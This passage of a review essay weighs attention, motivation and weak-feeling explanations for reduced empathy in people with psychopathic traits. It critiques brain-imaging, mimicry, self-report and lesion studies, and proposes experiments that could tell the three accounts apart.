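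This would be a good example of strategic empathy if it were reliable, but the researchers had not predicted it and found it only by exploring the data afterwards. It also only approached statistical significance, which the abstract does not mention. When researchers examine many features of a situation, one will often seem to matter by chance. The result suggests a reasonable hypothesis to test in a new, larger study, which the researchers themselves call for.

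### Sharing joy and sharing pain

If people avoid empathy to spare themselves pain, psychopathic traits should affect sharing other people's suffering more than sharing their happiness. The same might be true if psychopathy mainly weakens the response to distress. *The Asymmetry of Psychopathy's Association with Negative and Positive Empathy* compared empathy for suffering and for happiness in four studies with 1,004 people (547 American adults recruited online and 457 undergraduates).

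Questionnaires showed the opposite pattern. People who were more antagonistic or disinhibited reported less empathy of both kinds, but the link was stronger for happiness. This is hard to explain as a way of avoiding pain, because sharing in a friend's happiness is usually pleasant. It is easier to explain if people with psychopathic traits tend to have little reason to seek other people's company.

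However, the difference did not appear when participants had opportunities to empathise with strangers on a screen. Their psychopathic traits did not predict whether they preferred to share positive or negative feelings, so the researchers describe the difference as one in what people *report* about themselves. This result only compares two kinds of empathy, so it does not show that people high in these traits chose empathy as often as others overall.

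A few explanations could reconcile the questionnaires with the choices. People may think of friends and family when they fill in a questionnaire, and a lack of interest in others' happiness would be most noticeable in those relationships. A stranger's smile on a screen may mean little to anybody. Antagonistic people may also simply describe themselves as cold, whatever they choose in an experiment.

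Reports of this research can make the motivational account sound better established than it is. *Psychopathic individuals have the ability to empathize, they just don't like to* (Dolan, 2019) describes a study, co-written by the psychologist Petri Kajonius, of people high in psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Their ability to empathise did not seem to be impaired, but they were not inclined to use it. The headline attributes this to dislike, which is only one of several possible reasons for a low propensity to empathise.

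### Giving people a reason to understand

A more direct test is to give people high in psychopathic traits a reason to empathise and see whether they do it better. *Influencing motivation to empathize in individuals with heightened psychopathic traits* (Groat, 2021) reports three studies that tried this. They measured empathic accuracy, which is how closely a participant's judgement of someone's feelings matches what that person felt. This is closer to cognitive empathy than to sharing a feeling, but people are presumably more accurate when they care about the answer.

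Her first study, run in two parts with community members in a scanner, varied how close the other person was to the participant. Zaki gives closeness as one reason people seek empathy, so it should have improved accuracy, but people higher in psychopathic traits were less accurate about those closest to them. There were no overall differences in accuracy or brain activity.

In the second study, students had a practical reason to read the other person's emotions because they were trying to work out whether that person was lying. Groat expected students high in psychopathic traits to become more accurate, because people who are good at manipulation should find this worth the effort, but these students became less accurate. The third study compared the lie-detection condition with an explicit instruction to increase empathy. Psychopathic traits again affected accuracy when students were looking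 for lies, but not when they followed the instruction.

The result with the instruction resembles those of the scanner experiments with offenders. The attention account predicts it just as well, because the instruction makes attending to feelings the main task. The lie-detection result is more informative, because it appeared twice and went against the prediction. Perhaps students high in psychopathic traits looked for signs of deceit and stopped following what the person felt, or assumed that everyone was lying. Groat would need another experiment to test these explanations.

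Groat calls the support for her hypotheses mixed, but concludes that the results support motivational frameworks because empathy in people high in psychopathic traits varied with the person and the context. That conclusion is too generous, because the attention account also predicts variation, as what people notice depends on the task. Even a person whose emotional response is permanently weak will judge some people's feelings better than others'. The results would have supported the motivational account if empathy had risen when people had a reason to empathise, but in these studies it fell.

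The findings on closeness also conflict. Arbuckle and Cunningham found that people high in psychopathic traits treated their own group as well as other people did, which Zaki counted in favour of his theory. In O'Connell's study, people generally reported kinder motives towards members of their own group than towards outsiders, but those higher in psychopathic traits did not. Groat found them less accurate about the people closest to them. The three studies measured different things (behaviour, reported motives and accuracy), so all three could be right. But the idea that people with psychopathic traits empathise normally with those who matter to them has little support outside Arbuckle and Cunningham's study.

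### Could any result count against it?

We can find a motive to explain almost any behaviour. If people high in psychopathic traits empathise less than others, we can say they had no reason to bother, and if they empathise equally often, we can say they wanted to look good. The same problem arises with the students' choices about power. The researchers suggest that some of the empathy they had labelled "virtuous" may have been selfish, because it was meant to win over powerful people. They may be right, but then neither kind of choice would count against a selfish motive.

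The attention account runs the same risk of circularity. To avoid it, researchers need to measure motives separately from the empathy they are supposed to explain. Spantidaki Kyriazi, Bogaerts and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-method investigation of motive dispositions*, tried to do this with people outside clinical settings by combining questionnaires, a sharing task and recordings of facial muscle activity. The recordings were meant to detect slight smiles that could reveal enjoyment of hostile situations, which people may not admit or even be aware of.

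This is a reasonable reply to the charge of circularity, because measuring facial muscles can show that a theory about what somebody enjoys is wrong. But a person could enjoy hostility without having a reason to avoid empathy. To connect the two, researchers would have to show that the people who smile at hostile scenes also choose not to share a victim's feelings, and that they respond normally when they have a reason to.

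Researchers can also test the account by changing what an action costs. PsyPost's *Psychopathic individuals recognize unfairness but are less likely to punish it* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could punish someone for acting unfairly. When punishing cost them something, people higher in psychopathic traits did it less often and less severely than others. When it was free, they punished as often and as harshly as anyone else. A general inability to recognise unfairness or respond to it would not produce this pattern. The experiment was about punishment, and selfishness alone would explain the result. Unlike most of the empathy studies, though, it found a difference that disappeared when the researchers removed a specific cost.

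Defenders of the motivational account can also point out that the researchers correctly predicted the result of the Empathic Choice Task, which was that psychopathic traits were unrelated to how often students chose empathy. This gives the account some support, though less than it would if other theories had predicted a different result. A person with a weak emotional response can still tick "empathise" on a form, and so can a person with an unusually narrow focus when the form is all they have to attend to.

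Although the research lacks diagnosed offenders, Spantidaki Kyriazi argues that studies of ordinary people can give first indications of what to look for in prisons. But the explanation could differ for people with much stronger traits. Mildly callous students might feel much of what others feel and sometimes decide to ignore it, while men with the strongest traits might feel less to begin with. Offenders also have more at stake when asked about their motives, because a parole board may be interested in their answers.

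## Is some feeling still missing when they try?

A boy hits his younger brother to get a toy, and the brother bursts into tears. Most children in his place would find the crying unpleasant. According to the affective-deficit account, a child who will grow up to be high in psychopathy finds it much less unpleasant, so he learns less from it. As an adult, he may pay attention to someone's distress and have a good reason to share it, but still feel little.

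### How tears teach a child not to hit

In Blair's model, people find sad and fearful faces unpleasant without having to learn to, much as they do pain. When the boy hits his brother and sees him cry, his brain links the hitting with the unpleasant feeling, a kind of learning that depends on the amygdala. After a few times, the idea of hitting becomes unpleasant too, and he does it less. Happy faces encourage whatever seems to have caused them.

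Blair's earlier version, the violence inhibition model, concerned how an attack already under way is stopped. *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder* divides this process into two stages, in which the attacker first registers the victim's distress and then stops. A sad face can make an aggressive child stop attacking. If the first stage is weak, the attack continues and the child also does not learn from the victim's distress.

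According to *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents*, the lesson is an emotional sense that harming people is bad. In a later paper, Blair connects this sense with the fact that healthy children, from the age of 39 months, treat hitting someone, which hurts a victim, differently from breaking a convention, such as a rule about clothes. A child who had learned only that adults forbid both would have less reason to separate them. Blair predicted that people with psychopathy would not make this distinction, and an early experiment confirmed this.

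Parents often try to strengthen the lesson by pointing out how upset the victim is. Blair cites a 1997 study in which this and other kinds of positive parenting were linked to less antisocial behaviour in healthy children, but made no significant difference in children with psychopathic tendencies. This is hard for the attention account to explain, because the parent is directing the child's attention to the distress, although the parent can't make sure that the child takes notice.

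Some direct evidence also suggests that people with psychopathy respond weakly to others' distress. In two experiments from the 1970s, they had weaker bodily responses to signals linked with another person's distress, although a third experiment did not show this. Adults with psychopathy and children with psychopathic tendencies also have weaker bodily responses to sad faces.

Blair wrote in 2005 that no study had found a problem with happy, angry or surprised faces. But a 2012 meta-analysis by Dawel and colleagues, summarised in *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* (Künecke, Mokros and colleagues, 2018), found that people with psychopathy were also worse at recognising happiness and surprise. Blair's model can account for happiness, because children also learn from happy faces, but it has more trouble with surprise.

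The lesson may also fail for reasons other than a weak feeling. *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* compared 15 violent offenders high in psychopathic tendencies with 18 other men. A signal that people have learned to associate with something unpleasant normally makes them hold back. This effect was weaker in the men with stronger psychopathic tendencies, yet their amygdala reacted more to such signals during training. In these men, the problem may be that the emotional reaction does not influence behaviour as it should. However, the signals were not other people's distress, and the groups were very small.

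### How could someone who feels little respond on request?

The affective-deficit account has to explain why the offenders' brain responses in Meffert's experiment were closer to normal when she asked them to empathise. They may have drawn on what they knew about pain. Blair distinguishes our response to a person's face or voice from our response to other emotional information, such as hearing that "Adam just lost his house". We already know that losing a house is terrible, so the words can upset us even if we don't see Adam's face.

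Blair suggests that pictures of injuries work in the same way. We have learned from our own accidents that a finger caught in a door means pain, so seeing one is unpleasant. Meffert's films showed only hands, and none of the sad or frightened faces that matter most in Blair's model. An offender could therefore have responded because slaps are unpleasant to him, even if the other person's distress meant nothing to him. But Blair also reports that people with psychopathy are poor at learning to associate signals with unpleasant events, which weakens this explanation. The associations might have been too weak to produce much response until the offenders made an effort.

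The offenders may also have imagined being slapped themselves, which would activate the regions that Meffert measured and might be unpleasant. Many people use their own experience to understand someone else's, so this would not rule out empathy. But an offender could also imagine his own pain without going on to consider the other person's.

### Imagining one's own pain and someone else's

Decety and colleagues separated these two kinds of imagining in their study of 121 prisoners. In the scanner, the men saw 120 photographs of hands and feet for 1.4 seconds each. Some showed everyday accidents, such as a toe under a heavy object, and others similar scenes in which nobody got hurt. The researchers told the men to imagine the situations happening either to themselves or to someone else, and changed the instruction after every few pictures. They tracked the men's eyes to check that they were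 looking, and asked them afterwards whether they had followed the instructions.

When the high scorers imagined being hurt themselves, the usual brain regions responded, including the insula, the cingulate and the right amygdala, and the right insula responded more strongly than in the low scorers. When they imagined the accidents happening to someone else, the insula, part of the cingulate and the medial prefrontal cortex responded less than in the low scorers.

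In the right insula, high scorers responded more strongly than low scorers to their own pain, by roughly 0.6 standard deviations, and less strongly to someone else's, by roughly 0.7. Both differences are probably overestimates, because they come from the points where the groups differed most. Still, the reversal is hard to explain if people with psychopathy respond weakly to every unpleasant picture, or if they were not looking at the pictures.

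The affective-deficit account explains this result fairly well, because the response was weak only when someone else was in pain. However, one would expect a weak response to be linked mainly to the callous and shallow traits of Factor 1. The insula response correlated about equally with Factor 1 (−.27) and with the impulsive and antisocial traits of Factor 2 (−.25). Seara-Cardoso and colleagues got a different result when they asked people to imagine others in pain. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, insula activity was lower in people with more interpersonal and affective traits, while responses were stronger in people with more antisocial traits.

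### Did the instruction ask for feeling?

Decety and Meffert gave participants different instructions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Meffert told participants to try to feel what an actor was feeling, while Decety's instruction was "Imagine that these situations are happening to someone else". A man could follow Decety's instruction by thinking "that's somebody else's foot" and feeling nothing. If participants did this, the condition was closer to ordinary watching than to trying to empathise, and the weak response matches what Meffert found when offenders simply watched.

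Supporters of the affective-deficit account can interpret the difference in another way. Meffert's wording left offenders free to imagine that the slap was happening to them, and Decety's high scorers responded well when they did this. Decety's wording for imagining someone else's pain discouraged it. On this interpretation, offenders can respond strongly when they can draw on their own pain, but their response is weaker when they have to think about another person's.

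The experiments also differed in more than their wording. Meffert's experiment showed people deliberately hurting or comforting each other, while Decety's showed accidents. Decety's groups were also larger, which made a gap easier to detect. An experiment the size of Meffert's would miss a true gap of 0.6 standard deviations about half the time. A similar gap may therefore have remained in both experiments, even though only Decety detected it.

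Decety also did not include a condition in which the men simply watched. The gap might have been even larger without an instruction, which would mean that imagining someone else's pain helped somewhat. The experiment shows that one instruction did not close the gap, but it does not show that the instruction had no effect.

### Do they enjoy other people's pain?

When the high scorers imagined someone else in pain, they also had more activity in the ventral striatum than the low scorers did. This region is active when healthy people expect a reward, and Decety and colleagues suggest that psychopaths may find other people's distress pleasurable or exciting, but there is little evidence for this.

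The correlation between this activity and Factor 1 was .21, so Factor 1 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in activity. More importantly, the suggestion relies on inferring a feeling from brain activity (reverse inference), because the researchers do not report asking the men whether they enjoyed the pictures. They chose to look at the ventral striatum partly because it had been overactive in sexual sadists and in adolescents with conduct disorder, which made pleasure an obvious interpretation. But the region also helps to direct behaviour towards goals, and it might respond because a picture is striking or the task takes effort.

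The neighbouring dorsal striatum, which also has a role in reward, was more active across the whole sample when the men imagined someone else in the pictures than when they imagined themselves. Few people would take this to mean that the prisoners as a group preferred imagining someone else. The raised activity in the high scorers may well be real, since Decety found something similar in another prison, but we don't know what it means.

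### A stronger response without any instruction

For *Brain response to empathy-eliciting scenarios involving pain in incarcerated individuals with psychopathy* (2013), Decety, Laurie Skelly and Kent Kiehl scanned 80 prisoners, of whom 27 had high psychopathy scores, 28 had middle scores and 25 had low scores. The men watched short scenes of people being hurt and videos of faces in pain. The high scorers had less activity than the low scorers in the lower parts of the prefrontal cortex and in the periaqueductal gray, a small area of the brainstem. The University of Chicago's *Psychopaths are not neurally equipped to have concern for others* also reports lower activity in the amygdala and higher activity in the striatum.

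These results partly support Blair. He argues in his later paper that a morality based on care for others needs the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to work together, and both were less active in the high scorers. However, their insula was more active, and its activity rose with both Factor 1 and Factor 2. Nobody had told them to empathise. Shane and Groat, by contrast, found a weaker insula response in high scorers who were simply watching.

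Decety offered two explanations in an interview with MedicalResearch.com about the study (2013). Activity in the insula may reflect awareness of someone's pain. If so, psychopaths notice the pain, but this awareness does not reach the prefrontal regions that would make them care. Or the scenes may have been so vivid that they held the high scorers' attention even more than the low scorers', which would fit Newman's work on attention.

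The raised response was probably not due to chance. In *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population*, offenders with psychopathy who watched violent scenes had stronger responses than healthy controls in the insula on both sides of the brain, and in the orbitofrontal cortex, where Decety, Skelly and Kiehl had found a weaker response. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* pooled experiments on morality, empathy and mind-reading, and found lower activity in the right amygdala and higher activity in the insula.

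If the insula can respond strongly in people who are not trying to empathise and show little concern for others, a strong response there is poor evidence of shared feeling. This weakens the case that telling people with psychopathy to empathise restores their empathy, because much of the evidence for it comes from the insula. It also weakens the case that feeling is missing, because Decety's larger study relied heavily on a weak response there.

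The University of Chicago's press statement goes much too far in saying that psychopaths lack the basic "hardwiring" to care about others. Because a scan only shows how a brain responded on one occasion, it can't show that the response was fixed from birth or that the person could not have responded differently.

### Working out what a frightened person feels

In the experiment by Deming and colleagues, prisoners had to work out what emotion a hidden face would show, so they could not do the task while ignoring other people's feelings. They chose between two faces on each trial, so a guess would be right half the time. When the answer was fear, they were right about 75 per cent of the time on average.

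Prisoners with higher psychopathy scores were less accurate for fear, sadness and happiness, but not for anger. Blair's model predicts roughly this pattern, because children learn how to treat people partly from fearful, sad and happy faces, while angry faces have a different role. The correlations were modest, at about −.26 for fear, −.22 for sadness and −.32 for happiness.

But these figures compare each emotion with neutral scenes, and psychopathy was unrelated to accuracy on the emotion task as a whole. Part of the difference may therefore have come from high scorers doing relatively well on the neutral scenes. All three comparisons used the same 14 neutral scenes, so a few lucky answers could have affected every result.

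The reduction in brain activity occurred only for fear. It appeared in the left insula, the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, and regions towards the back of the brain that deal with vision and space. It did not appear in the amygdala, although fear scenes activated the left amygdala across the whole group. Deming and colleagues say that the orbitofrontal result fits theories like Blair's, but that the results further back do not follow from those theories.

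Some of the fear scenes contained a threat, such as a spider or a man with a bat. Deming and colleagues point out that high scorers may have been worse at processing the threat rather than the victim's fear. They also note that 14 trials per emotion may have been too few to reveal differences in brain activity for sadness and happiness.

The task asked prisoners to identify an emotion but did not ask them to share it. Deming and colleagues treat the result as evidence of a problem with cognitive empathy. The result shows that some differences remain when people have to think about another person's feelings. To show that a feeling is missing, researchers would need to ask participants to feel something and find that they did not.

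### Students who imagine a stranger's injury

*Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing*, the study of 100 female undergraduates, has the same limitation as Decety's. A student could follow the instruction to imagine that the injured person was "someone unknown" without trying to feel anything.

The researchers measured the late positive potential, a slow electrical response that begins about 0.4 seconds after a picture appears. More callous students tended to show a smaller response, with a correlation of −.24 when they imagined a stranger's injury and −.15 when they imagined their own. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. On one of the three callousness questionnaires, high scorers also responded significantly less to their own imagined pain (−.21).

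A further analysis removed whatever the response to a stranger's injury had in common with the responses in the other conditions. What was left still had a correlation of −.21 with callousness. This is better evidence that something specific to other people's pain matters, but it would be more convincing if the measurements were more reliable, because noise in the other conditions makes it hard to remove everything the responses have in common.

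The students' response to their own pain is also a problematic comparison. Pictures of injuries produced a clearly larger late positive potential than harmless pictures when the students imagined a stranger, but the difference was too small to be significant when they imagined themselves. The measure therefore provides little evidence about whether callous students responded normally to their own pain.

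The same paper describes a 2015 experiment by Decety and colleagues with an instruction that came closer to asking about feelings. Participants looked at injuries and focused either on how much concern they felt for the person or on how intense the pain would be. People with more callous traits had a weaker electrical response when they focused on their concern, but not when they focused on the pain.

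This is some of the best evidence that a deficit can remain when people attend to someone else's pain, because both instructions directed attention to the injury. But a callous person who checks how much concern they feel may find little and not try to feel more.

### Do their faces respond?

When we see someone smile or frown, our own facial muscles often move slightly in the same way, usually unintentionally. Some researchers think this mimicry is an early step towards sharing the emotion. Künecke and colleagues measured it in 261 men: 86 non-offenders, 95 offenders low in psychopathy, and 80 men high in psychopathy, all but one of whom were offenders.

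The men watched faces change from neutral to angry, happy or sad in a fifth of a second, and pressed a key to identify the emotion. Electrodes recorded the muscle that pulls the eyebrows together in a frown. The three groups did not differ significantly in their response to any of the emotions. The researchers concluded that this early response was intact in psychopaths and that the result conflicted with Blair's theory.

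Intact mimicry is largely compatible with Blair's view, however. His 2005 paper treats copying someone's movements and responding emotionally to their distress as separate forms of empathy, and he expects the first to be normal in psychopathy. A person could frown at a sad face and still not find the sadness unpleasant. The Finnish experiment, *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism*, is harder to reconcile with his view, because offenders with psychopathy had weaker responses in movement regions of the brain to almost every expression.

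Künecke's experiment also provides little evidence about distress. It left out fearful faces because no facial muscle responds to them reliably. On simple averages, the men frowned no more at sad faces than at neutral ones. In an analysis designed to remove measurement error, the non-offenders and low scorers did respond to sad faces, while the high scorers' response was close to zero. The gap of 0.22 standard deviations between non-offenders and high scorers was not significant, but an experiment of this size would usually miss a gap that small. The "high" group also included men whose scores were equivalent to only 25 on the PCL-R.

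Smaller experiments have found differences. Hagenmuller and colleagues reported that psychopathic offenders copied fewer yawns and laughs, but the study had only 12 offenders and 10 controls, and one person judged the videos. Eisenbarth, Alpers and Kosson told participants to frown or smile on purpose while looking at emotional faces and other pictures. Participants with more of psychopathy's affective traits moved their facial muscles less. So a difference can remain even when people make an expression deliberately, although someone can smile on command without feeling happy. In 2022, Deming, Eisenbarth and colleagues noted in *An examination of autonomic and facial responses to prototypical facial emotion expressions* that few studies had examined facial mimicry and bodily arousal together.

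### What people report about their own feelings

The most direct way to find out whether people share others' feelings is to ask them, as Stephanie Goodhew and Mark Edwards did with 300 adults whose average age was about 20. *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities* (Petrova, 2026) describes the results. The questionnaires measured affective empathy, cognitive empathy and empathic concern separately, along with three psychopathic traits, so they could see which kind of empathy went with which trait.

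Callous people reported much less affective empathy and less concern. Egocentric people reported less concern but roughly normal affective and cognitive empathy. Antisocial people reported only being worse at understanding other people's perspectives. Together, the three kinds of empathy accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in callousness but only 8 per cent of the variation in antisociality.

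Much of the 58 per cent may come from asking similar questions twice, which would make it weaker support for the affective-deficit account than it looks. A callousness questionnaire asks whether people are indifferent to others' feelings, and an empathy questionnaire asks whether they share or care about them. Someone who describes himself as cold on the first will probably do so on the second. When the Spanish researchers measured an electrical brain response instead, callousness accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in it.

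In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem. Trained staff scored the PCL-R from interviews and files, and only the empathy questionnaire relied on the 804 prisoners' own reports. Men with higher Factor 1 scores reported less concern for others, while those with higher Factor 2 scores reported less perspective-taking, once the researchers had allowed for the overlap between the two kinds of empathy. These results resemble Goodhew and Edwards's, although the participants were very different. The questionnaire and Factor 1 still overlap, because lack of empathy is one of the traits that count towards Factor 1.

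Radecki and colleagues also examined the thickness and surface area of the men's cortex. Men with higher Factor 1 scores had a larger surface area in 103 of 360 regions. But even in this very large sample, neither thickness nor surface area was related to the concern or perspective-taking the men reported. The researchers didn't measure affective empathy, the kind that matters most to the affective-deficit account.

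The usual doubts about self-reported empathy apply to both studies. Dolan (2026), in *Psychopathic traits are linked to a lack of physical and emotional connection*, describes a study of face-to-face interactions that did not rely only on people's general descriptions of themselves. The study suggests that people with psychopathic traits may have trouble sharing another person's emotions even when they identify those emotions accurately.

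Even a completely honest answer would not show whether a feeling is missing. The perspective-taking questions that Radecki and colleagues used measure the "tendency to spontaneously adopt the psychological point of view of others", not the ability to do so. The questions about concern ask how people usually feel. A man who could care about others but rarely did might truthfully give the same answers as a man who couldn't care however hard he tried.

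## What would tell the three explanations apart?

Comparing how people respond when they simply watch with how they respond when they try to empathise cannot show which explanation is right, because all three can predict exactly the same result. A simple model makes this easier to see:

response = A × u + K

A is the strength of feeling available to a person. He engages that feeling to a degree u, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). K is any substitute he produces on request, such as a memory of being slapped.

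Using invented numbers, take a man whose response is 4 when he watches and 10 when an experimenter tells him to empathise:

| Explanation | Watching | Told to empathise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention is elsewhere | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| No reason to empathise | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Weak feeling | 5 × 0.8 = 4 | 5 × 1 + 5 = 10 |

On the attention and motivational accounts, the man has feelings of normal strength but engages less than half that strength until someone instructs him. The two accounts differ only in why u is low. On the affective-deficit account, he has half the normal strength of feeling and already engages most of it when he watches. Trying harder adds only 1, and the substitute supplies the other 5.

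Many mixtures also fit. Even if we assume that u always reaches 1 on request, we have two measurements (A × u = 4 and A + K = 10) and three unknowns. Any A from 4 to 10 fits, as long as K makes up the rest of the 10. If A is 8, for example, he engages half his feeling while watching, and the substitute adds only 2 on request. A larger study would measure the 4 and the 10 more precisely but would not help determine A. To determine A, researchers have to engage the feeling fully without prompting a substitute, or measure something that the substitute does not affect.

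### What each explanation predicts

Without mentioning empathy, researchers could give the man a task that requires him to attend to someone's distress, such as pressing a key whenever a person in a film starts to cry. On the attention account, the crying is now part of his goal, so his response should rise to 10. On the motivational account, he has to notice the crying but has no new reason to share the feeling, so he should stay at about 4. If his feeling is weak, he should engage all of it and reach 5. In practice, 4 and 5 would be very hard to tell apart, so this task can test the attention account but can't separate the other two.

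Paying him to empathise would be a poor test of the motivational account, because a rise could support any of the three explanations. If he earns money by understanding how a woman feels, her feelings become part of his goal, so the attention account also predicts a rise to 10. Payment also gives a man with weak feelings a reason to produce a substitute for them.

To avoid this, researchers could keep the crying task and change only what he gains by caring about the person. On some trials she would be a stranger he will never meet, and on others his future partner in a game where people who get on well earn more. Nobody would ask him to empathise or check whether he did. His attention would be on the crying in both cases, so a further rise when she is his partner would point to motivation. The control is imperfect, because he might look at both people equally but think harder about the partner.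 Researchers could track his eyes and test his memory for details of the films to check for this.

They could also tell him to empathise while he remembers a seven-digit number. Producing a substitute presumably takes mental effort, so remembering the number should interfere with K and lower the response of a man with weak feelings towards 5. But a fall would be ambiguous, because the number might become his main goal and push the distress out of his attention, or the extra effort might make empathy seem not worth the trouble. A response that stayed at 10 would be more informative, because it would count against an effortful substitute.

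Finally, researchers could measure sweating and heart rate as well as brain activity. If the substitute mostly involves thinking, it may have little effect on sweating or heart rate, although vividly imagining one's own pain could affect both. Researchers could also give the participant a chance to make a sacrifice to help the person.

| Test | Attention is elsewhere | No reason to empathise | Weak feeling |
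| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watching | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Told to empathise | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Crying task, stranger | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Crying task, future partner | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Paid to empathise, free to attend to anything | 10 | 10 | 5 to 10 |
| Told to empathise while remembering a number | 10, or 4 if the number takes over | 4 to 10 | About 5 |
| Bodily response when told to empathise | 10 | 10 | About 5 |
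| Costly helping after being told to empathise | Rises | Rises, unless the cost puts him off | Hardly rises |

The crying task gives a different pair of results for each explanation: 10 and 10 for attention, 4 and 10 for motivation, and 5 and 5 for weak feeling. Researchers would also need to test ordinary participants to check that the task engages people's feelings at all.

### Looking for a dot near frightened eyes

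Sebastian, McCrory and colleagues (2014) tried something close to this in *Neural responses to fearful eyes in children with conduct problems*. They compared three groups of 17 boys aged 10 to 16: boys with conduct problems and high callous traits, boys with conduct problems and lower callous traits, and boys without conduct problems. In the scanner, the boys saw fearful and calm faces and pressed a key to show whether each face had a blue dot on it. In some blocks the dot could appear only near the eyes, and the boys were instructed to look there. In others they had to search the whole face. They made mistakes on only about 3 per cent of trials, so they were evidently looking in the right place.

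Other experiments had found that callous children's amygdalae respond weakly to fearful faces. If this is because the children don't look at the eyes, directing their gaze there should strengthen the response. Sebastian and colleagues expected this, but it didn't happen. This seems to count against the attention account.

However, the boys without conduct problems didn't respond more to fearful eyes either. Their right amygdala responded more to fearful faces when they searched the whole face. Sebastian and colleagues suggest that the amygdala is less involved in shifting gaze when a boy is already looking at the eyes. If so, its activity is a poor measure of how much of the fear in a face he has taken in.

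The boys were also looking for a dot, which they could find without considering whether anyone was frightened. On the bottleneck theory, a boy could look straight at frightened eyes and still filter out the fear because it was irrelevant to his task. With only 17 callous boys, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in their response of about 0.7 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

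Anderson and colleagues asked prisoners to judge the emotion itself, which is closer to the crying task, but only some of their results fitted the attention account.

Whichever task researchers use, they need to measure more than whether people recognise an emotion. In *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage*, Adolphs describes SM, a woman with damage to both amygdalae who recognised fear poorly. When she was told to look at the eyes, her recognition of fear became entirely normal. The affective-deficit account similarly proposes that people with psychopathy can respond normally when asked to empathise, even though part of the usual mechanism for empathy is still missing.

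### Other partial tests

The review *Born this way?* describes an experiment by White and colleagues that varied how much attention a task demanded. Participants' amygdala activity was lower than the controls' mainly when the task was easy. The attention account seems to predict the opposite, because a narrow focus should matter most when the task is demanding.

But a demanding task can reduce everyone's response. Suppose ordinary people have a response of 8 when they watch, and a man high in psychopathy has a response of 4. If a hard task cuts both responses to a quarter, they fall to 2 and 1, and the gap shrinks from 4 to 1 regardless of what caused the original gap. White and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence against the attention account. It also doesn't show whether people use a substitute when told to empathise. To test that, researchers would have to combine a demanding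 task with an instruction to empathise.

Groat came closest to changing the incentive when she made other people's emotions useful for detecting lies. But looking for lies also changes what people attend to, so even if accuracy had risen as she predicted, that would not have shown whether motivation or attention was responsible.

Tests of whether people will work to help others have a similar problem. According to *Individual differences in empathy are associated with apathy-motivation*, psychopathic traits in ordinary people are related to how much less they value a reward they must work for when it goes to someone else instead of themselves. A man who feels sorry for a person but does not want to work for her benefit would behave much like a man who feels nothing. Researchers could partly tell these men apart by also offering a way to help that takes almost no effort. If a man helps then,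 he has at least some reason to want her to be better off.

### Does brain damage reduce the wish to empathise?

In Blair's theory, the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, are central to caring about others. If damage to these regions also made people avoid empathy, a weakness in feeling might explain the lack of motivation in psychopathy. Two experiments from 2026 tested this by giving patients a task developed by Cameron and colleagues, in which people choose between two decks of cards.

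*Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* compared 21 patients who had amygdala damage with 22 patients who had damage elsewhere and 24 healthy people. The researchers expected the amygdala patients to choose empathy more often than the others, partly because of how SM, a patient with amygdala damage, had behaved. Although poor, she once gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger, and she walked for miles through a thunderstorm to comfort a friend.

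One version, like Cameron's, offered a choice between sharing a child's feelings and describing the child. In the other, participants chose between judging how another person would feel about a picture and judging how they felt about it themselves. These are the proportions of trials on which they chose empathy:

| Group | Sharing a child's feelings | Judging another person's reaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
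| Amygdala damage | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Damage elsewhere | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Healthy | 0.52 | 0.40 |

None of the differences between groups was significant. The researchers also report a Bayesian analysis that gives a 100 per cent probability of no effect, which is far too high. The amygdala patients chose empathy 9 percentage points less often than the healthy group, with a simple 95 per cent confidence interval from 22 points less often to 4 points more often. This gap is about 0.43 standard deviations, slightly larger than the gap in affective empathy that Campos and colleagues found for psychopathy. The study could reliably detect only a very large difference, of roughly one standard deviation between one group and the other two.

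All 21 patients had damage on only one side of the brain, so the other amygdala may have largely compensated. In earlier studies, people with one-sided damage recognised social emotions such as guilt about as well as others, although some had trouble with fear. So it is unclear whether these patients had weaker feelings for other people at all. The researchers found no significant differences in psychopathic traits either, but several participants never returned the questionnaires.

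Choices in the two versions of the task were also essentially uncorrelated (a correlation of .01). People who often chose to share a child's feelings were no more likely than others to choose to consider another person's reaction. The results therefore give no sign of a single, general willingness to empathise that amygdala damage could have reduced or left intact.

Unlike the healthy participants and the patients with damage elsewhere, the amygdala patients did not find sharing a child's feelings more unpleasant than describing the child. If people avoid empathy mainly because it is unpleasant, these patients should have chosen it more often. They may have been less bothered by the children's distress or, as the researchers also suggest, a kind of emotional apathy may have made the two decks feel much the same, since someone can write "she looks scared" without feeling anything.

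*Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* used the same two versions with 13 patients who had damage in that region, 13 with damage elsewhere and 16 healthy people. Damage to this region can make people so inconsiderate that doctors have called the result "pseudopsychopathy", so the researchers predicted that these patients would choose empathy less often than the others. They chose to share a child's feelings slightly more often (0.47, against 0.44 and 0.37 in the other two groups), and all three groups chose to consider another person's reaction on about a third of trials. The differences were not significant, but with groups this small the study could again have missed a sizeable one. The two versions were moderately correlated this time (.39), so it remains uncertain how much they have in common.

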